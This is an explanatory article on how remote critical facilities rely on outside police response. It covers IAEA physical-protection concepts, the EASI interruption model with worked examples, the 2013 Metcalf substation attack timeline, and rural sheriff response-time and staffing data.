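# Relying on outside police and military forces to protect remote critical facilities

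## What offsite response is and which sites depend on it

Offsite response is armed help that comes from outside a site, from people the site's operator does not employ, such as sheriff's deputies, state troopers, police tactical teams or, rarely, soldiers. Almost every business relies on it to the extent that someone there would call 911 during a burglary. It needs serious planning when the site holds something whose loss would hurt people well beyond the fence, such as a reactor or a transformer yard that feeds a city, and the operator keeps few or no armed guards. The site's defense then depends on outside responders who may be a long drive away when the alarm sounds.

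Most of the vocabulary for judging such arrangements comes from nuclear security. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civilian nuclear energy, published a full public account, the *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems*, in 2021. The handbook covers nuclear sites, but its logic applies to any fenced site that holds something valuable.

### Detection, delay and response

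Physical protection works as a chain. Detection starts when a sensor trips, a guard notices something odd or a gate check turns up the wrong person, and it ends only when somebody has judged the alarm to be real. If deer set off a fence sensor, that doesn't count as detection.

Delay is the time that barriers and distance add to an intruder's task. The IAEA assumes that intruders can eventually defeat any barrier, and it counts only the delay after first detection as useful to responders. A vault door that takes 20 minutes to cut gives responders no extra time if the first alarm sounds as the door opens. Barriers around a target do little against someone who shoots at it from outside the fence, so the IAEA treats these "stand-off" attacks separately, with remedies such as screens that block the line of sight and a wider controlled area.

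Response has two parts, and much of the confusion about police help comes from treating them as one. Interruption means that responders reach a position to confront the intruders before the intruders finish. The IAEA counts it as interruption only if enough responders, with the right training and equipment, reach the right place in time. Neutralization means that responders then stop the intruders by arrest, by force or by driving them off. This depends on how the two sides compare in numbers, weapons and training. Analysts multiply the probability of interruption by the probability of neutralization, so a low probability of either leaves the site poorly protected.

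In a hypothetical attack on a pumping station 30 miles from the county seat, four men with rifles cut the fence at 2:00 a.m. and set off an alarm. An alarm operator confirms them on camera at 2:02 and calls the sheriff. A deputy who happens to be nearby reaches the gate at 2:14, while the men are still working on the second door. His arrival is not an interruption in the IAEA's sense, because one deputy at the gate is neither a sufficient force nor in the right place. The men finish at 2:30 and leave. Six well-armed officers, who would probably have won a fight, are in position at 2:50. The response time is 50 minutes, measured from the first alarm until responders are in position to act, not the 14 minutes the first car took to arrive.

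A site can have thirty guards and no response force, because the IAEA treats the two as separate roles. Guards staff gates and alarm stations, patrol, escort visitors and assess alarms. Response forces must be ready to move, communicate and neutralize adversaries.

### The design basis threat

The design basis threat defines the attacker (numbers, weapons and skills) that a site must be able to defeat, and designers size everything else, including the response force, against it. Requirements can differ widely, as two samples in the IAEA handbook show. One involves an adversary with rifles, bulk explosives and a commercial vehicle. The other, for a site with a small quantity of nuclear material, is only to detect an intrusion, report it to the local police immediately and tell the regulator within 24 hours.

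The design basis threat for US power reactors includes vehicle bombs, but the government withholds the exact number of attackers and their weapons from the public. Few operators outside the nuclear industry have a design basis threat set by a regulator. An operator that hasn't decided what kind of attacker to plan for cannot show that six deputies would be enough, even if it knows how long they would take to arrive.

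### Three degrees of reliance

Sites differ in how much of this chain the operator keeps in its own hands.

The sites that depend least on offsite response can defend themselves and treat police as backup. Operating power reactors in the United States are the clearest case. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, the operator must be able at all times to detect, assess, "interdict" (roughly, interrupt) and neutralize attackers up to the design basis threat. It must keep at least ten armed responders inside the protected area, the fenced and alarmed zone around the plant, and may not give them other duties that could interfere with their response. Police have a much smaller role under the rule. The operator must notify them of a threat and, "to the extent practicable", keep current agreements with them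 that include estimated response times and capabilities. Helton (2020), then a director at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, emphasized the word "estimated" in *Crediting Law Enforcement Response in Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Reactor Security*. The emphasis is fair, because an estimate does not commit the police to anything.

At public meetings in late 2018, many reactor operators thought police could reasonably be expected to help neutralize attackers in the owner-controlled area, the company's land outside the protected area (Sullivan and Helton, 2020, *Crediting Law Enforcement Response in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Security Inspection Program*). They were divided on whether to seek credit for police help inside the protected area. Outside forces may take on a larger role, since the NRC (2026) proposed in June to let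 reactors rely partly or solely on outside armed responders.

A middle group of sites has no force able to defeat attackers, but has barriers meant to delay them until police or another outside force arrives. The stand-alone spent fuel store comes closest to this type. It keeps used reactor fuel in massive dry casks, often at a place where the reactor has shut down. Where such a store has its own specific license, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for the physical protection of stored spent nuclear fuel* call for two barriers, one at the perimeter and one that offers substantial resistance to penetration. The cask can serve as the second. Staff must monitor the alarms around the clock from two places, make random daily patrols and keep a documented liaison with a designated response force or the local police. The rule sets no minimum number of armed responders, so in effect the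 store relies on the cask to delay attackers.

The NRC justifies the lighter requirements by the strength of the casks and the absence of a fueled reactor. Storage facilities under this rule do not have to protect against the design basis threat. Those that operate under a reactor's general license still fall under the reactor rule, and their operators must request exemptions or alternative measures to get similar treatment.

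The sites that rely most on offsite response can only detect a threat and call for help. They include hospitals, laboratories and industrial firms that use large radioactive sources. Oregon's version of the requirement, the Oregon Administrative Rules' *Physical Protection Requirements During Use*, requires the user to describe the material and its protection to the local police and to tell them that it will request a timely armed response to any theft or sabotage. The user must repeat this at least every 12 months. If the police have not answered within 60 days, or decline to take part, the user has three business days to notify the state and the NRC. The rule puts no duty on the police, and if they do not cooperate, it requires only this notification.

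Most large substations, dams and data centers also depend on offsite armed response. The owners of the most critical transmission substations must follow CIP-014, an industry reliability standard that regulators ordered after gunmen shot transformers at a California substation in 2013. The standard requires a physical security plan with police contact and coordination details, but it doesn't require an armed force. Private hydropower dams fall under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's security program, which also relies on assessments and plans. A concrete dam's bulk would delay attackers considerably, but its gates and control room are much easier to attack. No general federal rule covers armed response at commercial data centers. Custom and customer contracts determine their protection, which consists of access control, cameras and guards, who are usually unarmed.

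| Kind of site | Degree of reliance | Rule or custom behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating power reactors | Defends itself, police as backup | Code of Federal Regulations: at least ten armed responders on site at all times |
| Stand-alone spent fuel stores (specific license) | Holds out until police come | Code of Federal Regulations: resistant barrier, staffed alarms, liaison with a response force |
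| Radioactive source users | Detects and calls | Oregon Administrative Rules: coordination with local police every 12 months |
| Critical substations | Detects and calls | CIP-014: security plan with police contacts |
| Dams | Mostly detects and calls; a few large federal dams have had armed forces | Owner's security plan, under federal oversight for private hydropower |
| Commercial data centers | Detects and calls | Custom and customer contracts |

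### Why the sites are remote, and why so few have an armed force

Critical facilities are built in remote places for reasons unrelated to policing. Reactors need cooling water, and federal siting rules require distance from dense population so that an accident would expose fewer people. Spent fuel is stored at the reactor site. Dams go where the river valley is suitable, and substations go where transmission lines meet. Developers of large data centers want big, flat, cheap parcels close to high-voltage power, with few neighbors to object. Sparsely populated areas with cheap land usually have a small tax base, which pays for few deputies. But remoteness also helps defenders, because strangers stand out and a long approach across open ground gives responders more time if the operator has sensors far enough out to detect it.

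The main argument against an onsite armed force is the cost of staffing it. Guarding one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four people working 40-hour weeks. Ten posts take 42 people, not counting cover for illness, leave and firearms training. A reactor earns enough to pay for that, but a utility with several hundred unattended substations could not afford to guard them this way and would probably do more good by spending the money on spare transformers.

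The law also makes companies reluctant to use armed guards. Private guards generally have narrower powers than police, and the company can be sued over how they use their guns. Even at a nuclear reactor, the Code of Federal Regulations limits deadly force to self-defense, the defense of others and other circumstances that state or federal law allows.

Most owners have never experienced an armed attack. That is a reasonable argument against spending heavily on a small risk, but it is weak evidence that present arrangements work. The IAEA warns against treating the absence of a challenge as proof of deterrence. This warning applies more strongly to a site that only detects intruders and calls for help, where an organized team would meet the same unarmed guard as a burglar.

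### Who comes, from nearest to farthest

American policing is local, so a rural site has a string of possible responders under separate commands.

1. Sheriff's deputies, or town police if the site lies inside town limits. They patrol the county and will nearly always be first. On a quiet night the whole shift may be a handful of people spread over hundreds of square miles.
2. Neighboring agencies: police from nearby towns and deputies from the next county, who come under mutual aid agreements if their own area can spare them.
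3. State police or highway patrol. Troopers have good cars and radios, but many of them work along the main highways.
4. A regional tactical team. Several agencies pool officers with training and equipment for armed and barricaded opponents, the kind of unit many people know as SWAT. In rural areas the members usually hold other police jobs and have to assemble first.
5. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which leads on terrorism cases. Its field offices have tactical teams of their own, and its national Hostage Rescue Team is based in Virginia.
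6. The National Guard, the part-time military force that a governor can call up. Most members have to leave civilian jobs and report for duty before they can go anywhere.
7. Federal troops, whose use inside the country depends on legal authority that a site operator has no power to invoke.

Helton gives a similar list for reactors, from sheriffs' offices and police departments through state police to the FBI and the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense. The list runs roughly from fast, lightly armed forces to slow, heavily armed ones. Deputies might arrive in time to interrupt an attack but are the least likely to neutralize a well-armed group, while the forces that could neutralize almost any group will usually arrive after the attack is over. A site that can hold out for 30 minutes in practice depends on the first two or three forces on the list, even if its emergency plan includes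 the others.

### Who is responsible for the response

Listing the agencies that might come is not the same as assigning them responsibility. The main international text on this point is the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), which specialists call INFCIRC/225/Revision 5. In the passages Helton quotes, it recommends that each state clearly define and assign responsibility for physical protection at every level of government involved, including response forces, while the license holder keeps prime responsibility. The text does not bind states by itself, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, describes it as the recognized international benchmark (NTI 2026). Lackner (2025) notes in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* that a revision is under way.

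The United States has followed the part of the recommendation about operators much more firmly than the part about response forces. Federal rules specify a reactor operator's duties. But the NRC has no authority over county sheriffs, so it can only require operators to seek agreements with them and stay in contact. The recommendation doesn't cover substations, dams or data centers. Operators of these sites can only ask for a commitment to respond, which the sheriff can refuse.

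## Working out whether help can arrive in time

A sheriff who is willing to send deputies still has to get them there before the intruders finish. Analysts check whether this is possible by putting the attack and the response on the same timeline. The arithmetic is simple, but realistic numbers are hard to find.

### The timeline, task by task

A hypothetical site in a rural county has a fenced equipment building and no armed guards. Deputies need 25 minutes on average to get into position after the first alarm. If the plan depends on a tactical team, that figure has to include the time its members take to assemble. The planner lists the intruders' tasks in order and estimates how long each would take people with the tools and skills in the design basis threat. Adding up these times backwards from the last task shows how much time the intruders still need at the start of each one.

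| Intruders' task | Minutes needed | Minutes left when the task starts | Chance that help arrives in time if the alarm comes then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the outer fence | 3 | 35 | 0.78 |
| Cross open ground with tools | 4 | 32 | 0.72 |
| Cut the inner fence | 2 | 28 | 0.61 |
| Cut through the building's steel door | 16 | 26 | 0.54 |
| Walk to the equipment room | 1 | 10 | 0.03 |
| Break through its door | 6 | 9 | 0.02 |
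| Wreck the equipment | 3 | 3 | less than 0.01 |

The last useful detection point is the latest point at which the intruders still need more time to finish than the responders need to prepare and travel. At this site, it is the moment the intruders start on the steel door, when they have 26 minutes of work left and the responders need 25 minutes to arrive. Sandia National Laboratories, the US government research center that developed much of this method, calls it the critical detection point. Sandia's training exercise *Path Analysis* (2011) has students find this point and calculate the task time remaining after it.

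With the same barriers in place, the time left for help to arrive depends heavily on the type of sensor. A simple contact switch on that door trips when the door opens, after the intruders have spent 16 minutes cutting, and leaves 10 minutes. A vibration sensor that trips when the saw starts cutting leaves 26 minutes, and an alarm on the outer fence leaves 35.

Suppose the owner spends heavily on a door that takes an hour to cut, but keeps the contact switch as the only alarm. The attack now takes 79 minutes instead of 35, but the deputies still have 10 minutes to arrive because, as Sasser (1978) notes in *Users Guide for EASI Graphics*, only delay after detection counts. An owner with money for either a stronger door or an earlier alarm should usually buy the alarm first.

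### The EASI formula

The chances in the table come from a model called EASI (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption). Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, introduced it at Sandia as a quick method that an analyst could run on a programmable pocket calculator. The mathematics appears in full in a report for the NRC by Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*. For a path with one sensor, the formula is:

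P(I) = P(D) × P(C) × P(R|A)

- P(I) is the probability of interruption.
- P(D) is the probability that the sensor detects the intruders.
- P(C) is the probability that the alarm gets through to the response force.
- P(R|A) is the probability that responders arrive before the intruders finish, given that the alarm reached them.

The last term holds the timeline. Call the intruders' remaining task time tₐ and the response time tᵣ. Help arrives in time if tₐ is greater than tᵣ. Bennett and Sasser treat the two times as independent and normally distributed, meaning that each follows a bell curve around its average. The difference between them then follows a bell curve too, which gives:

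P(R|A) = Φ(z), where z = (mean of tₐ − mean of tᵣ) ÷ √(variance of tₐ + variance of tᵣ)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below a point z standard deviations from its average. Pocket calculators of 1978 had no key for Φ, so Bennett and Sasser substituted e^(1.7z) ÷ (1 + e^(1.7z)), which is within about a percentage point of Φ(z) in the cases below.

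For the invented site, assume that each time has a standard deviation of 30% of its mean. With the contact switch as the only alarm, the intruders need another 10 minutes, give or take 3, and the response takes 25 minutes, give or take 7.5. On average, help is 15 minutes late. The combined standard deviation is √(9 + 56.25), or about 8.1 minutes, so z is −1.86 and the chance that help arrives in time is about 0.03.

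With the alarm on the outer fence, the intruders need an average of 35 more minutes to finish after setting it off, with a standard deviation of 10.5 minutes. Help now arrives an average of 10 minutes before they finish, with a combined standard deviation of 12.9 minutes, and the chance that it arrives in time rises to about 0.78. This assumes that the alarm works and the message gets through. If the sensor detects 90% of intrusions and 95% of alarms reach the sheriff, the probability of interruption is 0.78 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.67.

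Help would arrive too late in more than one attack in five even if every alarm worked, although the average delay after the alarm is 35 minutes and the average response time is 25. Including the chance that detection or communication fails raises this to one attack in three. When the average delay and response time are equal, help arrives in time only about half the time, which is why detection at the steel door, the last useful point, gives only a 0.54 chance of timely arrival. Raising that chance to 0.9 at this site would require about 45 minutes of delay after the alarm, nearly twice the average response time.

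Most sites have several sensors. EASI then adds up what each one contributes, counting a later alarm only in the cases where all the earlier ones failed. Writing P(Aᵢ) for the chance that sensor i both detects the intruders and gets its message through:

P(I) = P(A₁) × P(R|A₁) + [1 − P(A₁)] × P(A₂) × P(R|A₂) + …

In a worked example in the NRC report, a saboteur crosses a fence and open ground, then breaks through two locked doors to reach a vital component. The guard force needs 4 minutes to respond, and 90% of alarms get through. The door sensors each have a 97% chance of detecting the saboteur, but the camera over the open ground has only a 30% chance. The resulting probability of interruption is only 0.35.

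The better sensors detect the saboteur too late. When the outer door's alarm sounds, he has 3.6 minutes of work left, 24 seconds less than the guards need on average. At the inner door, he has six seconds left. About three-quarters of the protection comes from the mediocre camera, which can detect him with 7.6 minutes to go. Bennett and Sasser show that a better camera, with a detection probability of 0.8, would raise the result to 0.75. By Sasser's calculation, cutting the response from 4 minutes to 3 raises it to about 0.88, because the outer door's alarm then comes in time. A barrier in the hallway between the two doors does the same if it delays him by a couple of minutes.

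A guard force that lives on the site can perhaps cut its response time by a minute. An operator has much less influence over how long a deputy takes to drive across the county, so for offsite response it is usually better to invest in sensors that detect intruders earlier and barriers placed behind those sensors.

### Metcalf, April 2013

The attack that led to the CIP-014 standard can be laid out on the same kind of timeline. Shortly before 1:00 a.m. on April 16, 2013, someone began cutting communication cables near Pacific Gas and Electric's (PG&E's) Metcalf transmission substation, beside a highway south of San Jose, California. Most of the official times come from *PG&E Metcalf Incident and Substation Security* (Fugere, 2014), a presentation by an engineer at the state's utility regulator. The entries for 1:31, 1:45 and 1:50 come from a fuller chronology by the Wall Street Journal, quoted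 at length in Outside the Beltway's *Sniper Attack On Power Station In California Raises Terrorism Threat*.

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:58 | Someone cuts AT&T fiber-optic cables nearby |
| 1:07 | A second company, Level 3, loses a line |
| 1:31 | A camera records a streak of light, then muzzle flashes |
| 1:37 | PG&E receives a fence alarm |
| 1:38 | The first transformer alarm follows |
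| 1:41 | A 911 caller reports shooting |
| 1:45 | The first bank of transformers fails |
| 1:50 | Another light signal; the shooting ends after 19 minutes |
| 1:51 | Police arrive |

The time of the 911 call is in doubt. *PG&E Metcalf Incident* (2014), an earlier version of the regulator's slides, puts it at 1:30, which would be a minute before the first recorded muzzle flash, so 1:41 is probably right. The Journal traced the call to an engineer at a neighboring power plant whose phone still worked. A passing driver also reported "fireworks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sophisticated but low-tech power grid attack baffles authorities* (2014), but he reached the police in Gilroy, about 20 miles away.

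Police arrived ten minutes after the 911 call, which is faster than many rural sites can expect. The first car came 14 minutes after the fence alarm, and the shooters had finished after 13. Even an earlier arrival would not have counted as interruption. The officers who came at 1:51 could not get through the locked fence, saw nothing suspicious and left. The cameras pointed along the fence and into the site, but the gunmen were outside it. They were about 40 yards from the transformers by the Los Angeles Times' account, and the fence did not delay them because they never had to cross it.

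The loss of two telecommunications lines had given an earlier warning. According to Tellus Venture's (2014) report on the regulator's briefing, the two companies knew they had lost connectivity but not where or why, and told nobody. Two lines failing within nine minutes of each other beside a critical substation would have justified a phone call to PG&E, even though cables often fail for ordinary reasons and a sheriff will not send a car to every failure. That call could have come more than 20 minutes before the first shot.

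Accounts differ on how quickly deputies got more help. Deputies told Kovaleski, Wagner and Villarreal (2014), reporters for NBC Bay Area, that they asked for it when they arrived at around 3:30 a.m. and waited over five hours. The undersheriff had written to a member of Congress that the administration "immediately arranged" additional resources. By either account, the help would have been for the investigation, since the shooters had left by 1:51 a.m.

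The gunfire damaged 17 transformers, spilled 52,000 gallons of oil and cost $15.4 million in repairs. No customer lost power, because grid operators rerouted electricity around the substation. *Incident Investigation Report* (Cho, 2013), prepared for the regulator, found that PG&E had broken none of the state's rules, so an operator can evidently comply with them all and still have no defense against rifle fire.

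### What PG&E changed, and what went wrong again

Three days after the attack, armed police and contract guards, some of them armed, were at Metcalf around the clock, according to an internal PG&E report that Cherry (2013) forwarded to regulators in *ST/OEC Summary Update*. Guards and police had also gone to all of the company's critical high-voltage substations. PG&E's *2014 Internal Electric Incident Review* (2014) reports that over the following months the company improved the lighting, cleared vegetation and put up temporary fencing. PG&E also gave police tours and maps with coordinates, and asked them to patrol. Those last steps cost little and directly address the problem of officers arriving at a dark, locked site and not knowing what they are looking at.

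The company told the broadcaster KQED that it had also shielded equipment, blocked views into the site and planned a solid wall 12 to 16 feet high. Such a wall protects better against a rifleman than a second fence would. ABC7 News' *San Jose substation shooting Prompts CPUC report* later described a stone wall and patrolling guards at the site.

In the early hours of August 27, 2014, before the wall was up, burglars cut the fence and left with tools. The night's losses, including an earlier theft from the adjacent construction yard, came to $38,651. According to PG&E's own review, the first fence alarm reached the security control center at 2:02 a.m., and alarms continued for 41 minutes. The operator checked the cameras, saw no activity and cleared the alarms. The guards on site had orders to patrol the perimeter continuously but did not. A construction foreman noticed the hole at 6:00,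 and the sheriff's office arrived at about 7:30, nearly five and a half hours after the first fence alarm.

All the security equipment had worked as designed. PG&E blamed poor training and supervision in a control room with a very heavy workload. Six months earlier, the company had cut the job of roving guard supervisor, apparently to save money. It had also taken down some of the new lights because neighbors complained. Utility Dive, a trade news site, reported a $50,000 fine.

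The burglary shows how EASI users can set P(D) too high. A figure of 0.9 from a sensor's data sheet covers only the sensor, not the person who assesses its alarms. If that person wrongly dismisses half of the real alarms, detection at the invented site falls to 0.45 and the probability of interruption drops from 0.67 to about 0.33, even though the deputies drive as fast as before.

### Where the model can mislead

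EASI adds the variances of the separate tasks, which assumes that the time taken on one task is independent of the time taken on the others. In practice, a crew with a dull saw will be slow at both the fence and the door. The 30% spread used above allows for this because it applies to the attack as a whole. If each of the seven tasks instead varied by 30% independently, fast and slow tasks would partly cancel out. The standard deviation of the 35-minute total would fall from 10.5 to 5.5 minutes, and the calculated chance of timely arrival would rise from 0.78 to 0.86 without any change at the site.

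Alarms can fail together. The formula for several sensors gives each alarm its own chance, P(C), of reaching the responders, so a later alarm can make up for one that got lost. But an attacker who cuts a shared line stops every alarm that depends on it. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Metcalf attackers briefly disabled the local 911 system. An analyst can rerun the calculation with P(C) set to zero for every alarm that uses the main cable. If the result is zero, the site needs a second route, such as a radio link, that does not share the same trench.

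Assuming that response times follow a bell curve is also a convenience. Bennett and Sasser justify it by noting that the sum of many random times tends toward that shape. Response times for an on-site guard force may come close to it, but those for a rural county with two deputies on duty may not. Suppose that on four nights out of five a deputy is near enough to respond in 15 minutes, and on the fifth everyone is at the far end of the county and the response takes 65. The average is still 25 minutes. But a site with 20 minutes of delay would get help in time on 80% of nights, and spending money to raise the delay to 60 minutes would not improve that. When response times fall into clumps like this, the analyst should use the actual spread of times instead of a bell curve.

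The task times themselves are often guesses. Robinson, Wyss and Hendrickson, of Sandia, criticize the traditional method for adding up task times with little regard to uncertainty, complexity or the efficiency people lose when they perform one task after another. An owner can replace some guesses with trials, such as paying a crew to cut through a sample of the door and timing them. For the rest, Bennett and Sasser recommend changing one input at a time to see how much the result changes. At the invented site, the chance of arriving in time is about 0.89 with an average response of 20 minutes and 0.64 with an average of 30. A planner who cannot say which is nearer the truth should not present the estimate of 0.78 to a board of directors as a measurement.

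EASI gives a single number without estimating its uncertainty. *Adversary Path Analysis of a Physical Protection Design Using a Stochastic Approach* describes simulation software that uses random sampling to estimate both. The software was tested on a hypothetical nuclear facility, including against attackers with help from an insider.

An intelligent attacker is harder to plan for because he picks the route. EASI evaluates one path at a time, and Sasser concedes that it cannot identify which paths to examine. If the probability of interrupting an attacker is 0.9 through the front gate and 0.1 through a drainage culvert, the site should plan on 0.1. Later software automates the search. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1* analyzes a diagram of all the routes into a site and identifies those with the lowest probability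 of interruption.

The search covers only the attack routes that someone has included in the analysis. Before the shooting, KQED reported, PG&E had focused its security at Metcalf on crimes like copper theft. Copper thieves have to get through the fence, so a timeline based on them would have started there, but the gunmen did not need to enter the site.

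## Measuring response time to a rural site

The 25-minute average response at the invented site was an assumption, which a planner at a real site has to replace with a measurement. The average on a sheriff's website is a poor substitute because it usually leaves out the beginning and end of the response and often mixes emergencies with less urgent calls, such as dog bites. The City of San Francisco's *Response Time* notes, in explaining its own figures, that the United States has no national standard for measuring police response times. The planner therefore has to find out what each agency counted.

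### From alarm to position

A response has five stages. At the invented site, the 25 minutes might divide like this:

| Stage | What happens | Average minutes | In published police figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm verification | The alarm operator checks the cameras and decides that the alarm is real | 2 | No |
| Call handling | A 911 call taker questions the operator and creates a dispatch record | 2 | Sometimes |
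| Waiting for a free unit | The call stays in a queue until the dispatcher has a deputy to send | 3 | Usually |
| Travel | The first car drives to the gate | 12 | Yes |
| Site entry and briefing | Deputies wait for a second car, get through the gate, learn where the intruders are and move into position | 6 | No |

A sheriff who measures response time from when 911 answers the call to when the first car arrives would report 17 minutes for this site. That figure would be accurate, but it would leave out eight minutes that the operator needs to plan for.

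Police response times don't include the time spent verifying an alarm, since the police don't yet know about it. Agencies differ in how much call handling they count. In Palos Verdes Estates, a small city near Los Angeles, the clock starts only once the dispatcher has entered the caller's information and created a record, according to the Palos Verdes Estates Police Department's *Response Time Explained*. San Francisco starts the clock when a 911 call taker receives the call, under a data system it adopted in December 2019. That month, Police Magazine's *California Department Finds Response Times Longer than Hoped* reported that San Francisco police had revised their response time for the most urgent calls from five and a half minutes to seven. The new system probably explains part of the increase.

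Whether a call waits in the queue depends on its priority. According to the City of Olympia's *Police Response Times*, dispatchers in Olympia, Washington, send officers to a burglary in progress immediately but routinely hold calls that involve no danger or no crime in progress until someone is free. The wait can be long where there are few deputies. In the Deason Criminal Justice Reform Center's *The Rural Texas Sheriff* (2021), one rural sheriff described deputies taking six or eight hours to reach the scene of reported burglaries and thefts.

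Published figures omit the last stage because the clock stops when the first officer reports arriving. At Metcalf, the first officers to reach the substation could not get through the locked fence. A lone deputy who finds several armed people will usually wait for a second car, which may be much farther away. The public radio station WCMU (2023) reported that backup in Presque Isle County, Michigan, is 20 to 30 minutes away. Police1's *The rural policing paradox*, an article about a survey of officers, describes rural officers who routinely wait 15 minutes to two hours for backup. They still expressed confidence that it would be timely, so a planner should ask the sheriff for the expected wait in minutes.

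### What police agencies report

Few rural agencies publish response times for emergencies alone. Police in Albemarle County, Virginia, do, and they also separate rural calls from urban ones, according to Cville Right Now's *Rural calls present challenges for Albemarle County police*. CBS News' *New Stanislaus County Sheriff's Office report shows faster response times* gives an emergency figure for the parts of a California county outside any city. The averages in Shaw Local's *How quickly do DeKalb County sheriff's deputies respond to 911 calls?* and Who's On The Move's *Laurens County Sheriff's Office Releases 2025 Year in Review Statistics* (2026) cover all types of calls.

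| Place | Period | Calls counted | Measure | Minutes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albemarle County, Virginia, rural area | January–June 2025 | Priority 1 | Mean | 11:02 | Cville Right Now |
| Albemarle County, urban area | January–June 2025 | Priority 1 | Mean | 4:33 | Cville Right Now |
| Stanislaus County, California, unincorporated area | 2024 | Priority 1 | Mean | 7 | CBS News |
| DeKalb County, Illinois | 2024 | All | Mean | More than 18 | Shaw Local |
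| Laurens County, South Carolina | 2024 | All | Mean | 18.46 | Who's On The Move |
| Laurens County, South Carolina | 2025 | All | Mean | 17.40 | Who's On The Move |

The averages over all calls are longer mainly because most calls are not urgent. DeKalb's sheriff attributed his office's average to thefts, dog bites and similar calls, for which deputies drive at ordinary speed. In the year that the overall average got worse, the same office reached injury crashes and domestic disputes faster. An operator who used the 18-minute figure might overestimate the response time for an attack that the dispatcher treats as an emergency, and greatly underestimate it for an alarm that the dispatcher doesn't.

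An average over all calls can also come out far too low. Police databases often mix 911 calls with traffic stops and other incidents that officers start themselves, where the response time is zero because the officer is already there. If a county logs 60 traffic stops at zero minutes and 40 calls from the public at 20 minutes each, the average is eight minutes. Asher's *Police Are Taking Longer To Respond*, a review of data from 15 agencies, removed officer-initiated incidents before calculating anything.

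An average emergency response time gives little information about the slowest responses. In rural Albemarle, officers met their ten-minute goal on 54% of 102 calls. The median, the time that half of the calls beat, was therefore under ten minutes, even though nearly half of the callers waited longer than that. Slower calls pulled the mean above 11 minutes. The City of Sparks, in Nevada, shows its police as on target with a Priority 1 response of 6.0 minutes against a goal of under eight, but one call in four takes more than eight. A figure labeled an average may also be a median. The City of Fort Collins' *Average Response Time to Police Priority 1 Calls* reports a median of 4:07 for the second quarter of 2026.

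San Francisco prefers the median response time because its extreme values mostly come from data entry errors. In a county with two deputies, an extreme value may be accurate because both were 40 miles away that night, and an analyst who excludes it discards the case that matters most. The Portland Police Bureau in Oregon excludes calls that wait more than 14 hours in the queue or need more than three hours of travel. Those limits hardly affect a city's emergency figures, but a planner should ask whether the local sheriff applies a shorter limit.

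Some response times are missing from the records. In Chicago, officers must log their own response times, and the department has no system to ensure they do, according to *Chicago Police Department 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting*. An officer arriving at a shooting has more urgent work than logging the time, so the most serious calls may be the most likely to lack one. Researchers in Kansas City avoided this problem in 1975 by timing the dispatch tapes and sending trained observers to measure travel time, as the National Institute of Justice's *Police Response Time Analysis, 1975* (1984) describes.

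Surveys of sheriffs give more encouraging numbers. In May 2025, most respondents to Florida TaxWatch's *Florida Sheriffs' Offices Staffing Analysis* put their average emergency response under ten minutes. These averages cover whole counties, and deputies spend most of their time near the people who call them, so responses to a remote site are likely to be slower. More than two-thirds of the sheriffs also said response times had risen over the past five years.

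### How many deputies are on duty

Sheriffs' offices usually publish the number of people they employ, which is several times the number on patrol at any one time. The Sandoval County Sheriff's Office's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 63 sworn deputies for 3,714 square miles of New Mexico, or 1.7 per 100 square miles. Filling one position around the clock takes a little over four people, so if all 63 did nothing but patrol, about 15 would be on duty at once, or 0.4 per 100 square miles. The real number must be lower, since some deputies investigate crimes, supervise or are on leave.

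Other duties also take deputies away. The sheriff's office around Hays, Kansas, covers 900 square miles with 22 officers, including two detectives and a lieutenant. In 2025 it spent about 600 hours transporting inmates on roughly 200 trips, Hays Post (2026) reported, which is equivalent to having one officer away for about 7% of the year. The office is well staffed by rural standards, since slightly over half of US sheriffs' offices had fewer than 20 sworn deputies in 2016, according to the Deason Criminal Justice Reform Center.

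Counts of deputies on shift come mostly from local news, often from sheriffs who are asking for money, so they overrepresent places with staffing problems. In a 2024 report on Merced County, California, the Los Angeles Times noted that Tehama County, in the north of the state, had suspended daytime patrols in 2022. Calls in Sanders County, Montana, have nearly doubled in five years, according to the Daily Inter Lake. Lookout Eugene-Springfield reported that a call in Lane County, Oregon, can be an hour's drive away or more. Crossing Elbert County, Colorado, takes 45 to 60 minutes, according to *FirstNet Connects Rural Colorado First Responders* (Faulkner, 2024). Costilla County, also in Colorado, was answering only serious calls by August 2026, according to *Colo. Sheriff's Office Down to 3 Deputies as County Declares Staffing Emergency* (2026).

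| County | Date | On duty | Square miles | On duty per 100 square miles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeKalb, Illinois | 2024 | 3–4 deputies and a supervisor | 630 | 0.6–0.8 | Shaw Local |
| Merced, California (day) | May 2024 | 4 deputies | Nearly 2,000 | 0.2 | Los Angeles Times |
| Elbert, Colorado | February 2024 | 2 deputies and a supervisor | 1,800 | 0.17 | Faulkner |
| Presque Isle, Michigan | October 2023 | 1 deputy | Almost 700 | 0.14 | WCMU |
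| Lane, Oregon | 2026 | 3 deputies and a sergeant | More than 4,600 | 0.09 | Lookout Eugene-Springfield |
| Costilla, Colorado (at times) | August 2026 | 1 deputy | 1,230 | 0.08 | *Colo. Sheriff's Office Down to 3 Deputies* |
| Sanders, Montana (30–40% of the time overnight) | January 2026 | 1 deputy | 2,761 | 0.04 | Daily Inter Lake |

Costilla had three deputies left. Working one at a time for 40 hours a week each, they could cover 120 of the week's 168 hours. Covering the other 48 would require overtime.

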